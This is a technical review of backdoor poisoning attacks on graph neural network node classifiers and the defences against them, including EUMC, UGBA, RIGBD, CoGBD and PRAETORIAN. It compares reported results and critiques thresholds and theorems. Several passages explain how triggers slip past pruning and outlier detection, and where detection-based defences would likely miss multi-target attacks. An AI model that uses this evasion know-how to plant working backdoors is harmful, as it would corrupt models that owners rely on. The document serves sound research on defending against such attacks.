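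Once the pool is ready, the attacker draws a random target category for each poisoned node, attaches the best trigger from that category and sets the node's label to match. The draw includes the node's own category, so with three categories, about a third of the poisoned nodes keep their true label. As in clean-label attacks, the model learns less about the trigger from these nodes.

Li and colleagues report a training time of 117 seconds on OGB-arxiv with one A100 GPU, compared with 86 seconds for GTA, 99 for UGBA and 121 for DPGBA. Their analysis of the computation required leaves out building the pool, and it isn't clear whether the 117 seconds include it. Even if they don't, the attack needs little computation.

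### Results on six graphs

Li and colleagues attacked every category on six graphs. Besides the usual four, they used a Facebook graph with 22,470 pages in four categories and a Bitcoin graph with 203,769 transactions in three. Both are larger than the versions in the original GTA experiments. They followed the protocol of Dai and colleagues, except that 20% of the nodes have labels instead of 10%.

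In the table, the first number in each pair is the average ASR without a defence. The second is the lowest of the three averages under Prune, Prune+LD and outlier detection (OD).

| Graph | Targets | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | EUMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 87.7% / 15.1% | 83.1% / 84.8% | 87.3% / 80.1% | 97.4% / 93.5% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 86.9% / 33.4% | 88.9% / 85.8% | 91.5% / 89.5% | 96.4% / 95.0% |
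| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 79.2% / 37.6% | 76.4% / 56.1% | 80.1% / 33.3% | 90.6% / 86.5% |
| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 76.0% / 25.3% | 84.9% / 73.9% | 86.6% / 72.4% | 91.7% / 91.7% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 93.1% / 14.6% | 24.6% / 18.1% | 53.5% / 18.2% | 90.4% / 89.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 68.4% / 3.1% | 63.7% / 62.6% | 68.8% / 6.2% | 83.8% / 83.4% |

EUMC has the highest average in every setting except Flickr without a defence, where GTA's average is 2.7 points higher. None of the defences lowers EUMC's average by more than about four points.

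These averages include the baseline of $1/K$ that even useless triggers score. Without that one free success per node, the success rate on the remaining targets is

$$\frac{K \cdot \text{ASR} - 1}{K - 1}$$

The correction is largest when there are few targets or many failures. On Bitcoin, it lowers EUMC from 90.6% to 85.9% and UGBA from 76.4% to 64.6%. On Flickr, it lowers UGBA's score from 24.6% to 12.0%. EUMC's score on OGB-arxiv hardly changes.

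The lead on OGB-arxiv is less general than the average suggests. The table gives the results for each victim architecture without a defence.

| Attack on OGB-arxiv | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 74.2% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| DPGBA | 73.7% | 59.4% | 73.3% |
| EUMC | 78.3% | 98.6% | 74.8% |

EUMC is ahead of the next best attack by 25 points against the GAT, and by 4 and 1.5 points against the other two architectures. This table omits GTA because the preprint lists the same result for it on all three architectures, 68.4% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. This is almost certainly a copying error, so GTA's average on this graph is unreliable.

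Li and colleagues describe EUMC's performance as balanced across architectures. It is more balanced than that of some rivals, but its results on the best and worst architectures still differ by more than 20 points on three of the six graphs. The GAT was the most resistant architecture on Bitcoin and Flickr and the least resistant on OGB-arxiv.

On Cora, EUMC left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.4% compared with 82.5% for a clean model, while GTA lowered it to 77.4% and UGBA to 73.4%. The results on two of the other graphs need more careful interpretation.

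On Facebook, the unpoisoned models averaged 82.3%, and every attack appears to have raised this figure, SBA by more than four points. SBA's random trigger has no obvious way to improve a classifier, so the baseline is probably too low. Compared with the models poisoned by the other attacks, which scored between 85.8% and 86.6%, EUMC's 83.8% looks like a loss of two or three points.

On Bitcoin, clean accuracy was 78.3% in nearly every experiment, with or without an attack and whatever the defence, and the standard deviation was almost always zero. A model that assigned every transaction to the most common category would produce this pattern. If the models did this, they had hardly learned to classify transactions, so an attack could not make them visibly worse, and the unchanged accuracy is very weak evidence of whether an owner would notice one.

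### How strict the defences were

EUMC's resistance to pruning follows largely from its settings. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each graph.

| Similarity threshold | Cora | Pubmed | Bitcoin | Facebook | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning defence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attachment ($\tau_a$) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Optimisation ($\tau_L$) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

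The attachment threshold is never below the pruning threshold, so every edge between a trigger and its host passes the pruning test, apart from the one edge that the attack always adds. The optimisation threshold usually leaves an additional margin. On OGB-arxiv all three thresholds are equal, so an owner who prunes with a slightly higher threshold might cut many of the triggers.

The pruning threshold in these experiments was fixed at a level meant to remove the 10% of edges that join the least similar nodes, so the attacker did not have to guess it well. Li and colleagues set it at 0.1 on Pubmed and 0.2 on Flickr, whereas Dai and colleagues needed about 0.2 and 0.4 to remove the same 10%. The two sets of thresholds can't both be right for the same graph and features, so the newer experiments may have pruned fewer edges than intended. EUMC would probably still work at the older thresholds,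 since the thresholds used in its optimisation, 0.4 and 0.6, are higher, but nobody has reported testing this.

The results for outlier detection (OD) are more surprising because they conflict with those in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, where OD reduced the ASR of both GTA and UGBA to zero on four graphs. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, OD barely affected UGBA, whose ASR went from 88.9% to 89.7% on Pubmed and from 63.7% to 62.6% on OGB-arxiv. GTA kept an ASR of 88.6% on Pubmed. Because OD did not stop GTA there, passing it does not show that EUMC's triggers have typical features.

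Part of the reason may be the larger number of triggers. If Li and colleagues kept the earlier paper's 3% quota, OD could remove only about 80 nodes from the poisoned Cora graph, which contained 300 to 500 trigger nodes, depending on trigger size. Most of the triggers would stay in training even if the detector ranked them all as outliers. They would also raise the cut-off that the owner later applies to new nodes.

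This can't be the full explanation. On Flickr, the quota would be about 2,200 nodes, compared with at most 1,500 trigger nodes, and OD cut the ASR of GTA from 93.1% to 26.4%. But OD raised the ASR of DPGBA there from 53.5% to 79.7%, and Prune raised it to 68.6%. Removing nodes or edges could help an attack by taking away clean neighbours that compete with the trigger, but a gain of 26 points seems too large for that, and the preprint doesn't explain it.

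### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues tested the parts of EUMC on Flickr. In three versions, they started the optimisation from random edges, random features or random target categories. In the other three, they changed how the attacker selects or attaches a trigger. The table shows the average ASR over the three architectures and its standard deviation.

| Version | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
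|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 89.4% ± 9.7 | 88.8% ± 10.3 | 89.9% ± 9.1 |
| Random edges inside triggers | 82.0% ± 17.3 | 70.8% ± 29.6 | 78.4% ± 23.3 |
| Random features | 61.5% ± 37.3 | 66.1% ± 33.8 | 43.4% ± 34.6 |
| Random target categories | 67.4% ± 34.9 | 66.6% ± 36.0 | 79.3% ± 21.7 |
| Random trigger from the pool | 69.8% ± 35.6 | 74.0% ± 22.3 | 77.7% ± 24.2 |
| Link every trigger node | 79.7% ± 14.1 | 75.8% ± 18.2 | 88.8% ± 12.9 |
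| Link only the most similar node | 75.3% ± 25.2 | 76.1% ± 23.2 | 75.9% ± 23.7 |

The complete attack has the best average in every column. Real features seem to matter most, as expected with such small triggers.

The results vary too much to support finer conclusions. With a standard deviation of 37 points around an average of 61.5%, some runs probably succeeded almost completely while others nearly failed. Without a defence, the advantage of real edges over random ones is 7 points, with a standard error of about 5 if the deviations describe 15 independent runs. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because runs on the same architecture tend to give similar results.

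Some of the differences are also the opposite of what would be expected. With random target categories, discarding suspicious labels appears to help the attacker, raising the ASR from 67.4% to 79.3%. This looks like chance variation, and if so, other differences of about 12 points in the table could also be due to chance.

The complete attack does seem more reliable. Its standard deviation is about 10 points, mostly because the GAT is at 78.1%, while the other two architectures are at 94.5% and 98.6%.

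Li and colleagues also varied the settings on Flickr. Larger triggers helped only up to a point, so the team chose a trigger size of five nodes. The ASR first rose and then fell as they increased the attachment threshold, the similarity threshold or the weight $\alpha$. A very low attachment threshold links trigger nodes that look out of place, and a very high one leaves the trigger with a single edge.

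Pools of 40 triggers per category worked better than pools of 20 or of 60 to 100. Li and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain poorly optimised triggers. The number of poisoned nodes also limits how many triggers can be used. Flickr's 300 poisoned nodes give each category about 43, and each node carries one trigger, so a pool of 100 would leave more than half of the triggers out of the victim's training data. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, which uses a set of condensed triggers for one target category, found that varying the number of triggers between 20 and 100 made little difference on Cora. It also found no benefit from triggers of more than five nodes.

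On Cora, even EUMC's default pool of 40 triggers per category is larger than the number of poisoned nodes, which is about 14. The victim model therefore never trains on most of the triggers, yet the ASR is 97.4%. This may be because all triggers for a category end up alike, since the attacker tunes them against the same surrogate model. Some triggers might also work without any poisoning.

The second possibility is worth testing because the attacker selects candidates by their effect on a clean GCN. In the earlier example, the average probability of category 3 rose to 0.45 on a model with no backdoor, which would be enough to change the prediction for some nodes. The attack in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* needed no poisoning, although that attacker could read the model's weights. Li and colleagues don't report how often their finished triggers succeed against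 an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of EUMC's success rate is due to the backdoor.

### Why generators failed on Flickr

The number of target categories can't by itself explain UGBA's poor performance on Flickr, since UGBA did much better with 40 targets on OGB-arxiv (63.7%) than with seven on Flickr (24.6%).

Li and colleagues say Flickr's unbalanced categories expose a weakness of adaptive generators. The best argument against this is in their own table, where GTA, which also uses adaptive generators, reached 93.1% on the same graph with the same 300 poisoned nodes. OGB-arxiv is probably unbalanced as well, since subject areas in computer science also differ greatly in size.

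GTA's result is evidence against several other explanations. The attack worked even though its generators receive no more information about the categories than UGBA's do and it has to divide the same poisoning budget among seven targets.

The size of the generators is an equally weak explanation. With the settings Dai and colleagues used, a generator for Flickr has about 65,000 weights, so seven generators, one per category, have about 457,000. A full EUMC pool has 40 triggers for each of the seven categories, and each trigger has five nodes with 500 features per node. That makes 700,000 numbers, only about one and a half times as many as the generators have.

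The two remaining differences between GTA and UGBA are that UGBA chooses its poisoned nodes by clustering and forces triggers to resemble their hosts. EUMC chooses its poisoned nodes in the same way as UGBA and reaches 90.4%, so the clustering is unlikely to explain the gap, which leaves the similarity constraint. This is consistent with the result for DPGBA, which instead requires triggers to have typical features and reaches 53.5%, between GTA and UGBA.

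But EUMC also has a similarity constraint, with a threshold of 0.6 on Flickr, and it still works, so there are evidently triggers that resemble their hosts and can send nodes to all seven categories. The most plausible explanation is that UGBA's generators fail to find them. An unconstrained generator can separate the categories even from a poor start by making its triggers as extreme as necessary, while a constrained one has to find the few triggers that both resemble the host and favour the right category. EUMC starts from triggers that already favour the right category.

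Unequal category sizes could make this search harder for the rare categories. If so, Li and colleagues would be partly right about the imbalance, because it would hurt generators, but only when combined with a constraint.

In the ablation, EUMC still reached 67.4% on Flickr when it started from random target categories. That is 4.7 working triggers per node, against 1.7 for UGBA, so information about the categories can explain only part of the gap. EUMC's constraint is also looser than UGBA's, because it ignores the edges inside the trigger and covers only the poisoned nodes. EUMC can also attach a trigger by several edges, although it still reached 75.3% with one.

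Running UGBA with seven targets on Flickr without its similarity constraint would settle much of this. If it matched GTA's 93%, the constraint would be a necessary part of the explanation. A second run could keep the constraint and start each generator from triggers sorted by category using EUMC's probability shift.

However, GTA's success has little practical value against an owner who uses pruning. Under either form of pruning, its ASR on Flickr fell to 15%, about what ineffective triggers score with seven target categories. EUMC adds a way to reach many categories with triggers that survive pruning.

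### How noticeable the attack would be

Li and colleagues say that the attack has little effect on clean nodes because it poisons only a small proportion of the graph. The attack's budgets are considerably larger than those in UGBA's original single-target test.

| Graph | UGBA, one target | EUMC, all targets | EUMC, per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 100 | 14 |
| Pubmed | 40 | 150 | 50 |
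| Flickr | 80 | 300 | 43 |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 800 | 20 |

For each target, EUMC needs about as many poisoned nodes as UGBA or fewer, which is an achievement. But an owner who inspects the graph sees the total across all targets. On Cora, 100 triggers with five nodes each add 500 nodes to a training graph of about 2,170, so nearly one node in five would be fake. The attacker also adds 100 labels to roughly 500 genuine ones. Such an attack is hard to call unnoticeable. The claim is easier to accept on OGB-arxiv, where the 4,000 trigger nodes are about 3% of the training graph.

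Spreading the false labels over all categories does help the attacker in one way, because an owner who counts the labels in each category would see nothing unusual. On OGB-arxiv, EUMC adds about 20 false labels to each category, where the average number of honest labels is well over 600, while DPGBA put all its false labels into one category.

Li and colleagues argue that the triggers preserve the distribution of the graph's features because they come from the graph, but this is clearly true only of the initial pool. The optimisation then changes the triggers to make them more effective, and its loss contains nothing that keeps them close to the originals or to typical nodes. As in UGBA, the similarity term also doesn't limit the length of the feature vectors. How far the finished triggers drift would have to be measured. The preprint's comparison of edge similarities on OGB-arxiv, where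 EUMC's triggers resembled their hosts about as closely as UGBA's did, doesn't measure this.

A finite pool also means that triggers repeat. Flickr's full pool has 280 triggers, so an attacker who uses it on 1,000 nodes attaches each one three or four times on average, and some more often, leaving exact copies of its five feature vectors. A search for duplicates would find them, unless the attacker adds a little noise to each copy. Li and colleagues tested neither the search nor the noise. They also didn't test defences based on a trigger's effect on the model instead of its appearance. Yang, Tang and colleagues later used one such defence to reduce the ASR of multi-target versions of UGBA and DPGBA to at most 2.2%.

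## Defences that look for the trigger's effect, 2024 to 2026

Prune and OD examine what a trigger looks like, and an attacker can train a generator to pass either test. But an effective trigger still has to change the model's prediction, and since 2024 several defences have looked for that change instead. Most of them train a first model on the poisoned graph, use it to find suspicious nodes, and then train a second model to deploy.

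### Dropping edges at random

RIGBD, the defence proposed in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, tests how much each prediction depends on the node's edges. A poisoned node gets its false category from its trigger, so removing the edge between them should change the prediction sharply. A clean node usually has several neighbours that support the same category, so losing one changes its prediction less.

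The obvious test removes one neighbour at a time. This took 42.6 seconds on OGB-arxiv, and it failed when two edges joined the trigger to its host, because the remaining edge kept the trigger working. RIGBD instead drops every edge with a probability of 0.5, repeats this $K$ times (20 in the main experiments), and gives node $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\right)$$

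Here $p_i$ is the list of predicted probabilities with all edges in place and $p_i^k$ is the list in round $k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two such lists are. Each round has a 25% chance of removing both edges of a two-edge trigger, so the chance that none of 20 rounds removes both is 0.3%. Ten rounds on OGB-arxiv took 0.09 seconds.

The model used for this test averages the features of a node's neighbours and leaves out the node's own. If the node's own features were included, dropping edges would give them more weight and shift even clean predictions. For a node that loses two of its four neighbours, that weight would rise from one fifth to one third. An average over the neighbours alone stays the same in expectation when edges are dropped.

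In the paper's measurements, poisoned nodes had higher average scores than clean nodes with one to three neighbours. With UGBA on Cora, the averages were 12.7 for poisoned nodes and at most 0.7 for clean ones. The gap was smaller on Texas, a graph with little homophily, where the averages were 4.1 and at most 1.5.

To choose a cut-off, RIGBD sorts the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target category. It then goes down the list until it finds two nodes in a row with other labels, and treats every node above them as suspicious.

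Removing the suspicious nodes would not be enough to stop DPGBA. When the researchers removed all of its triggers from Cora's training data, the trained model still assigned 34.7% of attacked nodes to the target category, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. Part of DPGBA's success on Cora therefore comes from evasion, which doesn't depend on poisoning. On OGB-arxiv, only 5.4% of attacked nodes went to the target category, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

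RIGBD therefore trains the second model to resist the trigger. If $V_S$ is the set of suspicious nodes, it minimises

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_S} \log f(\tilde v_i)_{y_t} \;+\; \sum_{v_i \in V_L \setminus V_S} \ell\left(f(v_i),\, y_i\right)$$

where $V_L$ now includes all labelled nodes, poisoned or not. The first sum lowers the probability of the target category while the trigger is attached. This step, called unlearning, also weakens triggers that RIGBD missed. With a drop probability of 0.1 and only two rounds, RIGBD found 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Removing those nodes left an ASR of about 80%, but unlearning reduced it to 1.9%.

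In the main experiments, RIGBD reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 0.34% on each of six graphs, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. When DPGBA poisoned only ten nodes on Cora, RIGBD reduced its ASR to 0.05%.

SPEAR writes its trigger into a node's own features, so there is no trigger edge to drop. Pan and colleagues found that, under SPEAR, dropping edges changed predictions for poisoned and clean nodes by similar amounts. Against RIGBD, SPEAR kept an ASR of 62.3% on Cora, 90.0% on Pubmed, 96.6% on OGB-arxiv and 100.0% on Flickr.

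### Early learning and overconfidence

In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the trigger's effect during training. They found that a model's loss on poisoned nodes settles early, whether the trigger consists of added nodes or is written into features. This makes sense because the poisoned nodes share a pattern the attacker optimised to be easy to learn. The early drop then spreads to nearby clean nodes, until the losses of the two groups overlap. A defender therefore has to separate the groups at the right moment, and *LoSplit* adjusts the split to the losses as training proceeds.

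*DShield*, a defence presented at the NDSS security conference, instead criticises the assumption that loss drops rapidly on poisoned nodes, which it says was borrowed from work on images. Tests of anti-backdoor learning (ABL), an image defence built on that assumption, partly support this criticism. In the RIGBD paper, DPGBA's ASR under ABL was 11.4% on Citeseer but 86.7% on Cora. Pan and colleagues measured at least 94% on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr. These results don't rule out an early signal, because ABL needs the defender to choose in advance how many nodes to isolate. But early learning should be a poor way to detect clean-label attacks, since the model also quickly learns many ordinary nodes with true labels.

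*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three anomaly tests in a defence called MAD. One still tests appearance, by measuring the standard deviation of the values in each node's feature vector. The other two use trained models, one to find edges between nodes whose representations are far apart and the other to find nodes whose predictions have unusually low entropy.

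Entropy, the second term in BA-Logic's node score, is low when a model is confident. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90. An attacker trains triggers to make the model predict the target category with high probability, so triggers and their hosts tend to have low entropy. Many easy clean nodes also have low entropy, but losing a few of them probably does little harm.

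The standard deviation of a node's features can reveal triggers that cosine similarity misses. In the earlier example, multiplying the trigger's features by 14 left its cosine similarity with the host at 0.8, but the standard deviation of its features would be 12.25, compared with 0.5 for a clean node.

MAD removes anything in the most extreme 3% on any test for Cora and Pubmed, or the most extreme 1% for Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It kept the attack success rate of GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA to at most 3.8%, with attack budgets of 10 to 160 poisoned nodes. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

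The defence's weak point is its thresholds. Zhao and colleagues found that poor choices let the ASR rise sharply, and they recommend tuning the thresholds for each dataset. An owner can't do this directly, because measuring the ASR requires the attacker's triggers. The paper also reports that lowering the entropy threshold reduces the ASR, but the direction is probably misstated, since a lower threshold removes fewer nodes.

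MAD's fixed quota also limits how many trigger nodes it can remove. EUMC adds up to 4,000 trigger nodes to OGB-arxiv, while 1% of the poisoned training graph is about 1,400 nodes. MAD's tests can flag different nodes, but even together they might not remove every trigger.

### Comparing each node with its neighbourhood

CoGBD, the defence of Pan and colleagues, is meant to work against both trigger nodes and edited features. It starts from the idea that either kind of attack makes a node less like its surroundings. *MADE* (2024) had already used homophily to isolate poisoned samples, together with learned masks that remove the triggers. Pan and colleagues define a node's feature-based homophily as

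$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \cos\left(x_v,\; \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

where AGGR combines the features of the neighbours, for example by averaging. The table shows their average measurements for three attacks that add nodes.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GTA, poisoned | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| GTA, trigger | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
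| UGBA, poisoned | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| UGBA, trigger | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA, poisoned | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DPGBA, trigger | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Poisoned and trigger nodes have lower averages than clean nodes in every case, though the difference is small for UGBA's triggers. It is much larger for DPGBA's triggers, which only have to look typical.

Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that any effective attack gives poisoned nodes a lower expected homophily than clean nodes, but it can't hold that generally. If every edge of a trigger joins nodes with a cosine similarity of at least $T$, each trigger node's homophily is also at least $T$. Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 on Cora, where clean nodes have an average homophily of only 0.18. Attaching such a trigger to an average node would raise its homophily. The UGBA triggers in the table have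 a homophily of only 0.16 on Cora, so Pan and colleagues must have used a weaker constraint or failed to enforce it. On OGB-arxiv, the measured 0.80 matches the original setting.

CoGBD doesn't use the cosine directly. A GCN encodes each node, and two small networks then reconstruct the node's features $x_i$ and the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. If $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$ are the reconstructions, the node's error is

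$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i - \hat m_i \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x_i - \hat m_i \rVert^2$$

The last term is large when a node differs from what one would expect from its surroundings. CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. It cuts the edges of suspicious unlabelled nodes, which may be triggers, and trains the classifier to unlearn the labels of suspicious labelled nodes.

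Because some suspicious nodes are clean, CoGBD adjusts the strength of unlearning to the error:

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} (1-s_i)^a\, \ell\left(f(v_i), y_i\right) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{v_i \in V_S} s_i^{\,b}\, \ell\left(f(v_i), y_i\right)$$

The score $s_i$ should be close to 1 for nodes with large errors, but the printed formula has the wrong sign. With a temperature of 1, it gives a node two standard deviations above the mean error a score of 0.12, instead of the 0.88 implied by the surrounding text. A weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 usually gave the best balance between ASR and clean accuracy.

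CoGBD reduced the ASR of all three node-adding attacks to 2.9% or less on the four graphs. It reduced SPEAR's ASR to 7.3% on Pubmed and to zero on the other three graphs, including Flickr, where SPEAR barely changes a node's cosine similarity with its neighbours. On Flickr, CoGBD may have detected the size of SPEAR's edits, because the squared errors also depend on the length of the feature vectors.

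Removing the homophily term from the error on OGB-arxiv raised DPGBA's ASR to 79.3% and UGBA's to 54.2%, but SPEAR's stayed at zero. This also suggests that the term matters most against attacks that add nodes, although Pan and colleagues introduced homophily to cover feature attacks as well.

### PRAETORIAN's two scores

PRAETORIAN, a defence by Yang, Tang and colleagues, combines two scores to detect triggers. One is for attacks that spread their influence over several trigger nodes working together, and the other is for attacks that concentrate it in one or two powerful nodes.

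The internal-correlation score comes from a masked autoencoder, which hides a node's features and predicts them from the nodes around it. If $x'_i$ is the prediction, the score is

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\right)^3}$$

A prediction with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1,000, and one with a cosine of 0.5 scores 8. A high score therefore means that the node is easy to reconstruct, whereas OD and CoGBD flag nodes that are hard to reconstruct. When the autoencoder hides one node of a trigger, the other trigger nodes may provide enough information to reconstruct it. Clean neighbours usually provide less information about a hidden node.

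For the external-influence score, PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, masks one node's features, and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left(\text{KL}(p_j, \bar p_j) + \text{JS}(p_j, \bar p_j)\right)$$

The bar marks predictions after masking, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL. A neighbour whose probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8) after masking contributes 1.42, while a change to (0.85, 0.15) contributes about 0.01.

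Using either score alone lets some attacks succeed at high rates. With only internal correlation, GTA kept an ASR of 96.0% on OGB-arxiv, and with only external influence, UGBA kept 99.1% and DPGBA 92.7%. PRAETORIAN adds the two scores, giving more weight to the one that identifies more suspicious nodes on its own. The number of nodes identified is a rough guide to reliability, since false alarms could also raise a score's weight. On Pubmed, however, this weighting gave lower ASRs than equal weights for three of the four attacks.

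### From scores to unlearning

Most of the high scores belong to trigger nodes, which have no labels. To find the labelled hosts, PRAETORIAN first removes the edges between labelled nodes, so that scores don't spread between clean ones. It then spreads the scores along the remaining edges for as many steps as the classifier has layers.

It then checks whether the labelled nodes' scores form two separate groups. If they don't, it assumes there is no detectable backdoor and skips unlearning. If they do, it places the cut-off at the largest gap among the top 10% of scores. With scores of 9.1, 8.7, 8.2, 2.0 and 1.9, for example, the cut-off would fall after the third node.

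PRAETORIAN first uses labels at this point. It groups the nodes above the gap by label and keeps each group with at least five members. If one group remains, the defence takes that group's label as the target category and continues down the list to find more nodes with that label. If several remain, it treats each as a separate backdoor. It then looks for high-scoring trigger nodes near each group.

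Finally, PRAETORIAN trains a classifier on the rest of the graph while discouraging it from predicting each group's label on the suspicious hosts and triggers. This step is essential because removing the detected nodes and retraining still left an average ASR of 66.1%.

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN on four graphs against SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. The table averages all 16 combinations.

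| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 67.9% |
| Prune | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| RIGBD | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| OD | 53.2% | 65.4% |
| GNNGuard | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.55% | 68.8% |

Models trained on unpoisoned graphs averaged 69.5% accuracy, so PRAETORIAN recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The highest ASR under PRAETORIAN was 3.7%, for UGBA on Pubmed. On average, it found 94.6% of poisoned nodes and 91.2% of trigger nodes, with a precision of about 98.5% for each. Its main drawback is running time, as computing the scores took about 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv.

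### What the theorem covers

Yang, Tang and colleagues support the two scores with a theorem. Let $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$ be the change that a trigger $\mathcal{T}$ causes in a host's category scores. They split it into two components:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{T}) = \text{EI}(\mathcal{T}) + \text{IC}(\mathcal{T})$$

The external-influence component EI is the sum of the effects each trigger node would have alone. The internal-correlation component IC is the rest of the trigger's effect, which comes from combinations of nodes. If two trigger nodes raise the target's score by 0.2 and 0.3 separately but by 2.0 together, EI is 0.5 and IC is 1.5.

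The theorem assumes that a successful trigger causes a change of at least some size $\Theta$. It then follows that

$$\lVert \text{EI}(\mathcal{T}) \rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert \text{IC}(\mathcal{T}) \rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta$$

If both parts were smaller than half of $\Theta$, they couldn't add up to $\Theta$. The result is correct, but the same argument works for any quantity split into two parts. It also applies to an influential clean neighbour, so it doesn't show that triggers can be told apart from clean nodes.

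PRAETORIAN also doesn't compute EI or IC, which would require testing every subset of a trigger. Its two scores are proxies that can differ greatly from EI and IC. Suppose that, in the averaging example, a host has two real neighbours and three identical trigger nodes, with $sw = 3$. One trigger node alone raises the host's score by 0.75, and all three together raise it by 1.5. EI is therefore 2.25, and IC is $-0.75$ because each additional node contributes less than the first. But the internal-correlation score might be very high, because an autoencoder could easily reconstruct one of three identical nodes from the others.

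The evidence for PRAETORIAN is therefore mainly experimental, so its tests against attackers who adapt to the defence are important. When these attackers kept clean accuracy close to its usual level, they achieved an ASR of at most 18.1%. Attacks with an ASR above 80% lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points on Cora but only about 2 on Pubmed, a loss that would be easy to miss. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that these attacks also add so many nodes that a simple check of node degrees would reveal them.

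### Defending against several target categories

Attacks with several target categories are a problem for RIGBD because its cut-off rule assumes only one. Suppose an attack divides its poisoned nodes equally among seven categories, and these nodes fill the top of the list in random order. The chance that the second and third nodes both have a different label from the first is $(6/7)^2$, or 73%. RIGBD would then stop after flagging one node, and unlearning would cover only that node's category. With forty categories, the chance of this rises to 95%.

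CoGBD has no such rule. It unlearns whatever label each suspicious node has, so it should work with several target categories without changes. However, Pan and colleagues' main experiments use only one.

PRAETORIAN's grouping by label was designed for attacks with several target categories, and Yang, Tang and colleagues tested it on versions of DPGBA and UGBA with several targets. DPGBA's ASR fell from 90.4% to 0.0% and UGBA's from 96.0% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.9%. They don't state which graph they used or how many targets the attacks had. The graph was probably Cora, which has seven classes, so there would be at most seven targets.

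None of the reported tests of RIGBD, MAD, CoGBD or PRAETORIAN includes EUMC, and Li and colleagues tested EUMC only against Prune, Prune+LD and OD. Its resistance to defences that measure a trigger's effect therefore seems unknown.

PRAETORIAN may be less successful against EUMC than against the other multi-category attacks. On Cora, EUMC poisons 100 nodes, and about 500 other nodes have genuine labels. PRAETORIAN searches for a gap only in the top 10% of these 600 nodes, so it would miss at least 40 of the poisoned ones. With one target category, it would find more by continuing down the list, but it doesn't do this when there are several. Unlearning might still counter the effect of the missed nodes, as it did when RIGBD found only a small share of DPGBA's poisoned nodes. The 10% limit wouldn't matter on OGB-arxiv, where EUMC's 800 poisoned nodes are well under 10% of the labelled ones.

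EUMC can also link a trigger to its host by up to five edges. At RIGBD's default settings, the chance of dropping all five in at least one of 20 rounds is only 47%. This would be easier to fix than the single-target rule. Raising the drop probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the chance to 97%, and that change didn't make the detector less precise in the RIGBD paper's tests.

### Why RIGBD's results differ so much

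RIGBD performs very differently from paper to paper. The table shows DPGBA's ASR against RIGBD, with the number of poisoned nodes in brackets.

| Graph | *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* | Zhao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% (40) | 12.3% (10) | 12.4% (40) | 75.5% (10) |
| Pubmed | 0.03% (160) | 11.8% (40) | 1.6% (160) | 95.9% (40) |
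| Flickr | 0.0% (160) | 12.8% (80) | 9.8% (160) | 85.7% (160) |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0% (565) | 11.4% (160) | 0.02% (565) | 61.5% (565) |

The remaining ASR, averaged over GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on these graphs, is about 0.01% in RIGBD's own paper, 9% for Zhao and colleagues, 5% for Pan and colleagues, and 65% for Yang, Tang and colleagues. The 65% is higher than the 55.4% in the earlier table because it excludes SBA.

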